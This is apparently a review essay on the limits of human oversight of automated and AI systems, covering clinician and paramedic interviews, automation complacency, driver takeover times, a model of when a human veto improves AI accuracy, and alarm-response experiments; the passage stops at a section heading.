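Interviews with people who do this work give reasons that a trust score leaves out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, interviewed 22 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals who use AI tools daily, including triage and monitoring systems. The nurses said the tools save time, but most check the output by hand and want to make the final decision. One described overruling the triage system when it misjudged a patient with several illnesses. Another said the system made her work feel like a doctor's, but "I do not have the authority of a doctor". Under Sterz and colleagues' account, that nurse would lack causal power whenever she could see an error but could not change the decision.

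Of 25 US ambulance crew members interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), nine also raised the question of who is liable when AI advice is wrong. Nineteen worried about accuracy, 15 about extra workload or distraction, and 11 about losing their professional autonomy. One paramedic feared that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around". Four thought that consulting an AI could take too long, especially if they had to verify its answer. Their suggestions for useful AI included transcribing speech, logging treatment times, tracking protocol steps and calculating doses. Transcripts and treatment logs leave decisions to the crew, but the interviewees also suggested help with diagnosis.

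*Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026) argues that fire commanders make little use of decision aids at the scene because designers assume that commanders gather information and compare options. Experienced commanders more often recognise a familiar pattern and mentally test the first plausible action, so a screen full of data may add to their workload. Kern and colleagues want systems that help commanders understand the situation but leave the judgment to them. The paper draws on earlier research and an ongoing project, and does not report how many firefighters hold this view.

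*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff. Their trust in AI depended on tests on local patients, transparency, their institution's backing and clear rules about who is accountable. The researchers chose participants for variety and aimed to understand their reasoning, not to measure how common each view is. The same limit applies to the other interviews, so although 19 of 25 ambulance workers raised accuracy as a concern, it does not follow that 76% of the profession worries about it.

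### Stated trust and actual reliance

Respondents to these surveys were under no time pressure and faced no consequences. The German participants typically spent about 25 minutes on four imaginary consultations and the follow-up questions. Respondents in the experiments described here were not told how long the overseer would have to act. Someone who wants a pilot to approve every avoidance manoeuvre might reconsider after learning that the pilot has only a few seconds to decide.

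Trust ratings also do not reliably predict what people do. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI and chose whether to reject its help, verify its work or delegate the task fully. Across 392 trials, delegation tended to rise with trust, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match). Yet in 79% of the trials with high trust, people rejected the AI's help or verified its work. By contrast, the students in Skitka's flight simulations underrated their aid but followed most of its wrong instructions. People may readily verify an AI's work when doing so has no downside, but verification may be the first step they skip when an alarm is sounding.

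In the medical experiments, too, behaviour and intentions changed less than opinions. Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% saved the link when they believed a doctor had written the advice, 19% when they believed AI had, and 23% when they believed both had. These differences were not statistically significant. In the first German experiment, the AI's suggested diagnosis lowered trust but had no significant effect on willingness to follow the doctor's advice.

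### Raised trust and warranted trust

Higher trust in an AI system is desirable only if the system deserves it, and a survey can show that only if the researchers know when the system is right. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes a suitable design. Clinicians read 21 fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation that the researchers have made correct or incorrect in advance. They accept or reject each recommendation and rate their trust in it, so the researchers can see whether clinicians trust and accept the correct recommendations more than the incorrect ones. Most of the surveys above have no such check, so they would record the same gain in trust whether the overseeing doctor catches errors or approves everything.

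Suppose that DocBot, in In-Mind's imaginary hospital, is right for 90 patients in 100, and doctors working alone are right for 80. A doctor who approves every plan leaves the figure at 90. A doctor who wrongly changes only five of the 90 good plans must correct five of the ten bad ones to break even. Patients may well trust this hospital's plans more than those of a fully automated one, even though the plans are no safer.

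In-Mind argues that such reassurance does harm. Patients may accept a diagnosis they would otherwise have questioned, believing the doctor can explain or change it, and hospitals may adopt the system more widely as a result. Time pressure makes this worse, because the public may find an overseer with ten seconds just as reassuring as one with ten minutes.

The reply is that a useful system can't help people who refuse it. Bracic and colleagues warn that patients who distrust AI may avoid care that involves it, and Schaffernak and colleagues warn that doubts about a diagnosis can delay treatment. If a clinician's presence brings in patients who would otherwise stay at home, it may protect them even when the clinician never corrects the AI. But Bracic and colleagues also point out that a strong preference for a clinician limits how much AI can help places with too few clinicians.

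The importance of the public's survey answers depends on who has to accept the system. A resident who doubts a flood warning may stay at home and drown, so the warning's effectiveness depends partly on public trust. A person in cardiac arrest does not choose the software that listens to the emergency call, and airline passengers do not choose the collision avoidance system. In these cases the call-taker and the pilots have to accept the system, and reassuring the public adds little to safety.

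## Models of how much time and attention oversight needs

Overseers who reassure the public must also notice faults and act on them. Whether they can depends on how well they pay attention to a machine that rarely fails, how many seconds they need to respond, and how well they can tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. Simple models of attention, time and error rates give rough limits on what oversight can achieve.

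### Why supervision weakens as automation improves

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its human operator. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. Automating the easier tasks could make this remaining work more difficult.

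Vigilance experiments from around 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the display, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give operators something to catch, but they would stop trusting it.

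Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the operators of the time were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would never acquire.

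The most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the least practice at catching errors. If a triage program makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions, a nurse who reviews 50 decisions a day would see such an error about once every 200 working days.

Bainbridge also doubted that an operator could check the computer. If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Green raised much the same objection to human oversight of government algorithms nearly four decades later.

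*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on a handful of studies and does not measure how far performance declines. Lecture slides published by NASA describe the pattern it would predict, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, criticises the field for treating human variability as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that few safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. That ability is a good reason to keep an operator, but operators get little practice at adapting during long hours of monitoring.

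An overseer with too much to do can fail as badly as one with too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent, checking seemingly reliable automation too little, when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. A triage nurse who is also answering the phone and calming a relative will give less attention to an automated score that is nearly always right. This is sensible up to a point, because a check that almost never finds an error takes time from more useful work. But each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile, even though the rare error is still just as dangerous.

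Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping effects of attention. Someone who pays less attention to the other evidence becomes prone to both omission and commission errors. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. If they are right, telling the nurse to be more careful will help less than having someone else answer the phone.

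### Adding up the seconds

Even an attentive overseer needs time. The time budget is long enough only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect ≤ time available

Car makers have to work out how much time a driver needs when a self-driving system reaches its limits and asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, divides this time budget into takeover time and a buffer. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake, so it includes noticing, understanding, deciding and beginning to act. The buffer must cover the rest of the manoeuvre.

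At 120 km/h a car travels about 33 metres a second. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include, drivers at that speed who had 5 seconds to take over did so after 2.10 seconds on average. The car covers 167 metres in 5 seconds and 70 metres before the average driver responds, which leaves 97 metres for stopping. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 69 metres, so this driver could stop with a little under 30 metres to spare.

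A driver who takes one second longer has 63 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h. Using a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds on average, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). With that delay added to the 2.10 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 60 km/h. Both impact speeds are underestimates, because they assume full braking from the first touch of the pedal.

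Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from an automated car, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time use more of it, for instance to check their mirrors, so takeover time is not a fixed reaction time. When Gold and colleagues gave drivers 7 seconds instead of 5, the average rose from about 2.1 to 2.89 seconds, but the drivers given 7 seconds still had more time left, 4.1 seconds compared with 2.9.

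Average takeover times give little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same research, describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. They add that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well. Liang and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers had 7 seconds to take over at 120 km/h. Young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower would respond after about 5.9 seconds, with 38 metres left, too little to stop in.

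Drivers may respond more slowly in real emergencies than in these experiments. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Drivers also responded about one second faster to the second takeover in an experiment than to the first, but an emergency on the road may be a driver's first in years.

Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended and found an average buffer of 6 seconds, on top of 2.65 seconds to take over. At 120 km/h, a car that allowed this much time would have to detect a situation it could not handle nearly 290 metres ahead. But drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes get worse again when the budget is unnecessarily long.

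### An obstacle in plain view

A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem, but a driver who supervises the car continuously may get no request because the system has not detected the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this situation in three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. In one experiment, they simply asked 30 drivers to supervise a car that drove itself. Within half an hour, 11 had looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared and the car braked by itself.

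The researchers gave the other 76 drivers more help, explaining the car's limits in writing or in a class and reminding them to watch the road if they looked away. For 30 minutes the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a bag of rubbish. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning, so the drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a second-by-second analysis of the same drives, put the obstacle about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, away at that point. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds.

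Drivers showed surprise about 7½ seconds before reaching the obstacle, having glimpsed it earlier from the crest of a hill, whether or not they trusted the car to handle it. But those with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, and about half of those 21 never steered. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed.

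The drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle but waited for the car to deal with it. Almost all said afterwards that they had expected it to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. The car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, so it was reasonable for them to trust its steering, but they also trusted it to deal with the obstacle, which it could not do. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to see the threat and also understand that they need to act. Holding the wheel made no clear difference. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to.

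The link between trust and crashing is only an association, because drivers rated their trust after they knew whether they had crashed. Some also said that hitting the object on a test track probably would not have been dangerous. No group drove by hand, so the experiment cannot show how many drivers would have crashed without automation. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants began to avoid hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised hands-off automation than when they drove themselves.

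### Minutes in the control room

Plant operators often have minutes to respond rather than the seconds drivers have, but they may also have more to work out. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, divides an operator's response into identifying the alarm, diagnosing its cause, choosing an action and carrying it out. One or two people may run an entire plant from a central control room, so an alarm can concern any of several areas. A serious disturbance can set off so many alarms at once that operators cannot find the original cause. The consultancy recommends assessing each critical alarm at every step of the response, because a low average alarm rate does not show that an operator could respond to a critical alarm.

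Understanding the current state of a plant can take a long time. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been watching the automation lacks this detailed picture when an alarm sounds, so if they have to act quickly, they act on very little information.

Bainbridge matched the operator's role to the speed of the failure. Shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Operators can shut a plant down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If they have less time, they may be able to gain some by using a response they have practised so often on a realistic simulator that it needs little thought. Pilots respond to TCAS II in a similar way, flying a rehearsed manoeuvre without stopping to diagnose the conflict.

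For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as can happen in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, Bainbridge saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, and did not treat human monitoring as an option. She argued that if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

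### When a veto improves on the AI

An overseer with enough time can still make decisions worse. Suppose an AI chooses between two options, such as sending an ambulance or not, and is right with probability *a*. A person reviews every choice and reverses a share *r* of the AI's errors and a share *f* of its right answers. Because there are only two options, reversing an error always produces the right answer.

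The final decision is right if the AI was right and the person left its answer alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or if the AI was wrong and the person corrected it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*r*. Adding the two gives:

probability that the pair is right = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

The AI alone is right with probability *a*. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*r* − *af*, so the veto helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *af*, which means the person must correct more errors than they introduce.

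An AI that is right 95% of the time makes 9,500 right decisions and 500 errors in every 10,000. An overseer who corrects 30% of the errors and overrides 5% of the right decisions fixes 150 and spoils 475. Together they are right 91.75% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. An overseer who corrects 70% of the errors and overrides 2% of the right decisions fixes 350 and spoils 190, which raises accuracy to 96.6%.

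The condition can also be written as *r*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The required ratio rises steeply as the AI improves:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | *r* must exceed *f* by a factor of | Highest tolerable *f* if the person corrects half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The arithmetic agrees with Bainbridge's argument. A better AI needs a more discriminating overseer, yet gives that overseer fewer errors to learn from.

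To improve on an AI's decisions, a doctor has to know when to defer to it, as well as be good at the underlying job. In-Mind describes an imaginary program, DocBot, that is right 90% of the time, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time. If there are only two possible treatments and the doctor overrides DocBot whenever they disagree, the final choice is always the doctor's, so accuracy falls to 80%. Gaube and colleagues call it "synergy" when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, and they treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. According to In-Mind's review of the research, human involvement tends to make decisions less accurate where AI exceeds human expertise.

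The Volvo experiment gives a rough estimate of *r* for one kind of error. The car failed to avoid the obstacle in all 76 drives and 55 drivers corrected it, so *r* was about 0.72. Judging whether a veto helps also requires *f*, which can't be estimated from those drives because the car never handled an obstacle correctly.

### Haste, delay and unequal harm

Haste could change *r* and *f* in different ways. Suppose the better overseer above, with *r* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.02, has too little time to check and approves almost everything. If *r* falls to 0.20 and *f* to 0.01, the pair is right 95.05% of the time, so the overseer adds almost nothing. If the overseer instead makes snap judgements, and *r* falls to 0.50 while *f* rises to 0.06, accuracy drops to 91.8%, which is worse than the AI alone. These values are invented, and only experiments on AI advice under time limits can show how hurried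 people err.

Waiting for approval also takes time. Let *d* be the share of right decisions that come too late because of the review. The probability of a decision that is both right and on time is then:

(1 − *d*) × [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]

The better overseer raises accuracy from 95% to 96.6%, but this benefit disappears once *d*, the share of right decisions that review makes too late, exceeds about 1.7%. If *d* is 2%, the pair succeeds only 94.7% of the time. A system that acts without waiting for approval doesn't delay its right decisions, but the person may have to undo an action already under way.

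The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. The weaker overseer, who fixes 150 decisions and spoils 475, is still worth having if the average error they correct would have done more than about 3.2 times as much harm as their average wrong override. Sending an ambulance to someone who does not need it usually does far less harm than failing to send one to a cardiac arrest. An overseer who lowers overall accuracy may therefore still save lives, especially if they can add ambulances but not cancel them.

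A single value of *a* also averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose the 95%-accurate AI can flag the 1,000 decisions in 10,000 that it is least sure of, and only 600 of those are right. If the weaker overseer reviews only these, with the same *r* and *f*, they fix 120 errors and spoil 30 right answers. Accuracy rises to 95.9%, whereas reviewing everything would lower it to 91.75%. This supports Sterz and colleagues' suggestion to show overseers only the outputs that need review. But people may find the flagged cases hard too, and nobody would catch the 100 errors among the decisions the AI didn't flag.

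With more than two options, an overseer can recognise a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. Both *r* and *f* may also change over time as the overseer's skills fade and their trust in the AI grows. The formula also leaves out what the overseer contributes beyond individual decisions, such as reporting a recurring error so that developers can fix it.

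## Laboratory experiments on alarms

People cannot watch a quiet display for long, so Bainbridge argued that an alarm must monitor it instead. The alarm's designer must choose a threshold, which is how much evidence of danger sets it off, because an emergency and a harmless event can produce similar sensor readings. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of this problem, separates the threshold from how well the alarm can tell dangerous cases from safe ones, which depends on its sensors and software.

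A lower alarm threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms. The same trade-off applies to the timing of warnings. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, Jones points out that an earlier warning gives the driver a better chance of avoiding a hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, since the hazard may disappear by itself.

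### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, depends on how common the danger is as well as on the detector. Let *p* be the share of cases that are emergencies, *h* the share of emergencies that set off the alarm, and *q* the share of safe cases that set it off. True alarms then make up *hp* of all cases and false alarms *q*(1 − *p*), and Bayes' rule gives:

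PPV = *hp* / [*hp* + *q*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose software monitors 100,000 emergency calls, detects 99% of cardiac arrests and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other calls. If one call in 1,000 is a cardiac arrest, the software detects 99 of the 100 arrests but also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 calls, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are true. If one call in 100 is an arrest, it raises 990 true alarms and 990 false ones, so 50% are true.

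Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the detector is very good. A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms true, but it also misses more real events. On the usual assumption that the evidence follows a bell curve both in calls with an arrest and in calls without one, cutting the software's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower its detection rate from 99% to about 94%. With one arrest in 1,000 calls, nearly half the alarms would then be true, but the software would miss about six arrests in every 100 instead of one. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, is often low even for very sensitive detectors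 with very strict thresholds.

Few people can work out unaided how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, describes an experiment in which 48 doctors had to calculate how likely a disease was after a positive test. They got it right in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients.

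### What false alarms and misses do to people

Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction between complying with alarms and relying on their silence, and argued in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses do different kinds of harm. After many false alarms, people comply less, so they answer a true alarm late or not at all. After many misses, they stop relying on silence and keep checking the instruments themselves. They may then catch what the alarm misses, but they have less attention for other work.

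An experiment by Dixon and Wickens, summarised by Schuler, largely fitted this prediction. Participants flew ten simulated missions while watching gauges for failures. An alarm that gave five false alarms mainly harmed their monitoring of the gauges, while one that missed five failures mainly harmed their performance on other tasks. With so few errors, a weaker effect could easily have gone undetected.

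In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) therefore tested alarms that made many more errors. Thirty-two students followed a target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 out-of-range readings but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range readings.

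Misses did not reduce compliance. After a true alarm, students with the miss-prone alarm responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an alarm took to spot the same failures. The students with the false-alarm-prone alarm were probably checking the gauge first, since they accepted 93% of the true alarms but only 35% of the false ones.

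False alarms also made people rely less on the alarm's silence, which Meyer's distinction does not predict. While the alarm was silent, students who had received false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss, so people may conclude that the system is generally unreliable without considering which kind of error it makes.

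Later results are mixed. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a steering task and a traffic display with an alarm for approaching aircraft. Twelve pilots had an alarm with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Twelve others had one with a lower threshold, which gave four false alarms for every miss. The second group steered more accurately and was much better at telling conflicts from safe passes. About 72% of the second group's alarms were true, compared with 56% for the false-alarm group in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, so a moderate number of false alarms may do little harm. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit when most alarms are false.

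Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether noticeability explains the difference. In a simulated drone task, 68 people used a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error reduced trust by a similar amount. People complied less with the aid prone to false alarms and relied less on the silence of the aid prone to misses, as Meyer would expect. False alarms may still have reduced reliance, but less than misses did. The safest conclusion is that false alarms reduce compliance and can also reduce reliance, especially when they are frequent and conspicuous.

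Distrust can also spread to equipment that works. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. If this happens in control rooms, one unreliable alarm could weaken operators' response to all the others.

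### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

When people cannot tell which alarms are true, many answer only some of them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

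Probability matching, or answering alarms in proportion to how often they are true, produces more errors than a fixed rule. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because they ignore some true alarms and still answer some false ones. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match even when there is no pattern to exploit, and that many recognise the fixed rule as better once someone describes it. Matching seems to be a first intuition that people can correct if they have time to think.

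Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found a less uniform pattern in the first of four experiments in Berlin. Fifty-six students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system monitored the quality of each container of product. They had five seconds to send a container back for rework and could not check it. The alarm was equally good at telling bad containers from good in all five groups, but the researchers varied the share of bad containers so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group.

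On average, students answered nearly every alarm when 70% or 90% were true, but only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true. Individual students differed widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Two control rooms with the same alarm could therefore respond very differently, depending on who is on duty.

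Ignoring the alarms was a sensible choice under the rules of the experiment. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. With 10 true alarms in every 100, a student would have lost 160 points by answering them all and gained 160 by ignoring them all. Ignoring them also left more time for the arithmetic, which earned points.

The payoffs are different in an emergency. Answering an alarm is worthwhile if PPV multiplied by the harm of a missed emergency exceeds (1 − PPV) multiplied by the harm of a needless response. Only 9% of alarms from the call software above are true, so answering them is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than about ten times as bad as a needless response, as a missed cardiac arrest surely is. But each needless response immediately takes the operator's time and interrupts their work, while someone else bears most of the harm of a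 missed emergency. An operator with other urgent work can therefore have good reasons to skip alarms that the organisation needs answered.

A call-taker who matched probabilities would answer about 9% of that software's alarms. The software would detect 99 of every 100 arrests, but if the call-taker picked which alarms to answer at random, only about nine of those arrests would get a response because of an alarm.

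Manzey and colleagues draw two conclusions about alarms that people cannot check. When misses are much worse than false alarms, operators should be required to answer every alarm, as pilots are when they receive a resolution advisory from TCAS II. When more than half the alarms are true, they see no real need for a person in the loop and would automate the response, since people answer nearly all such alarms anyway. The second conclusion holds only if needless action is fairly harmless. Reworking a good container wastes a little effort, but needless hard braking on a motorway could cause a crash.

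Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed trust ratings from what appear to be the same 56 students. The more often students thought the alarm was right, the more often they responded to it, and their trust ratings did not improve the prediction of response rates. Students reported the least trust in the alarm that was right half the time, less than in the one that was right 10% of the time. They may have interpreted "trust" as predictability, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is at least consistent. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed other studies and found only a weak average correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it.

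### Checking an alarm before answering it

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check whether an alarm was true. A check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, and the students could not do the arithmetic during that time. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and no student ignored more than 90%. They made the right decision on 98% of these alarms, compared with 87% in the group whose alarms were 90% true, where many students complied without checking.

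Students were more willing to risk a needless response than a missed fault, although both lost them the same number of points. When 90% of alarms were true, they often accepted the 10% risk and complied without checking, but when 10% were true, they checked even though ignoring an alarm carried the same risk. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, checking reduced the number of orders completed by about 19% compared with the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

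A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. The students checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. In the fourth, another 60 students had the shorter check but also had to open and close valves in sequence to change a coolant. The added workload changed the pattern. Students with the least reliable alarm ignored most of its warnings, and those whose alarms were 70% true mostly complied without checking. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% of alarms were true.

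The busier students also relied more on silence. In the second experiment, students never checked a silent alarm when silence was right 98% of the time. When it was right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of silences without the extra task, but only about 9% with it. Heavy workload therefore made students less likely to check for either kind of error, even though the information was still one menu away.

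Schuler reviewed 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true (PPV), the share of alarms that people obeyed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. The two shares were equal when roughly 70% of alarms were true, but that figure is rough because only three studies provided data on checking. An average can also hide a split like the one in Berlin, where some people answered almost every alarm and others almost none.

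These experiments provide less evidence about decisions that must be made quickly. The Berlin students had to start a check within five seconds, but then had no time limit for finishing it. An eight-second check would not fit into the five seconds that pilots have to begin a TCAS II manoeuvre, though a call-taker with a few minutes would have time for one. When there is too little time to check, people are in the same situation as the participants in the first experiment, many of whom ignored alarms that were true half the time or less.

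### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, shows how probable the danger is. It might turn amber when an emergency is possible and red when one is likely. The operator can then answer red alarms at once and leave amber ones until there is time to check.

The experiments disagree about whether graded alarms help a busy person. In a 1988 study by Sorkin and colleagues, which Schuler describes, six students each completed about 8,000 trials with either a two-level or a four-level alarm while steering with a joystick. The four-level alarm helped only when steering was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe compared two-level and three-level alarms in two experiments with student pilots. When steering was difficult, the pilots with the three-level alarm responded more slowly in the first experiment and were worse at telling conflicts from safe passes in the second. The graded alarm gave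 no overall benefit.

One reason may be that the graded warnings gave pilots little extra information. In the first experiment, the top-level warning was true 81% of the time, the ordinary alarm 78%, and the middle-level warning 48%. In the second, the top-level warning was true 71% of the time, the ordinary alarm 72%, and the middle-level warning 50%. Because the middle-level warning was about as likely to be false as true, a pilot who heard it still had to look at the display.

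Manzey and colleagues cite a later experiment by two of them in which graded alarms did better, significantly improving decisions when people could not check for themselves. A simpler measure is to tell people beforehand how often the alarm is right. In Schuler's own experiments, participants who were told this adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn it from experience.

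When an operator has seconds to act, an amber warning helps only if the operator already knows how to respond. Pilots do not have to estimate a probability to respond to either of the two TCAS II advisories. If a warning reported only a 40% chance of collision, they would still have to decide what to do and would not have time.

### Frequent alarms and rare emergencies

Emergencies in these experiments were far more common than in real life. The Berlin students judged about six containers a minute, and even in the group with the fewest faults, one container in 20 was faulty. Dixon and colleagues staged a failure in half their trials. At the Berlin pace, an emergency that occurred once in 1,000 cases would appear about once every three hours, and many experiments are shorter than that.

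Because events were frequent, participants also learned how reliable the alarm was. The Berlin students practised on 100 containers, heard a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the alarm's true error rates. An operator who gets only occasional alarms, and may never learn which were true, cannot estimate reliability as accurately. If 9% of alarms are true, there is about a 15% chance that the next 20 will all be false, and a run like that could persuade an operator that the system is useless.

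Laboratory alarms also differ from real ones in ways that could change the results. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that answering an alarm took only a mouse click, which may have made students comply more than real operators would. Equal penalties for both kinds of error may have made students ignore more alarms than they would with lives at stake. These biases work in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which is larger.

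False alarms outside the laboratory may also be easier to forgive. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) distinguishes random false alarms, which make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary ones, where the system detects a hazard but the driver does not. A driver warned about a pedestrian who then steps back can see why the car sounded the alarm. The false alarms in the Berlin plant had no visible cause, so the students could learn from them only that the system was often wrong.

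Trained staff might respond better than students because they have a duty to answer and have rehearsed what to do, or worse because they have heard the same false alarm for years. Studies of alert fatigue in hospitals and records of how controllers and pilots respond give more direct evidence than laboratory experiments, because an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot reproduce the first true alarm after months of false ones.

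## Experiments on AI advice when time is short

Unlike an alarm, AI advice proposes an answer that people can compare with their own, if they have formed one and have time. Researchers have put pathologists, novice luggage screeners, puzzle solvers and army cadets under time pressure to study how they use such advice. The results conflict, partly because the experiments shortened different stages of the decision.

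### How often wrong advice overturns a right judgment

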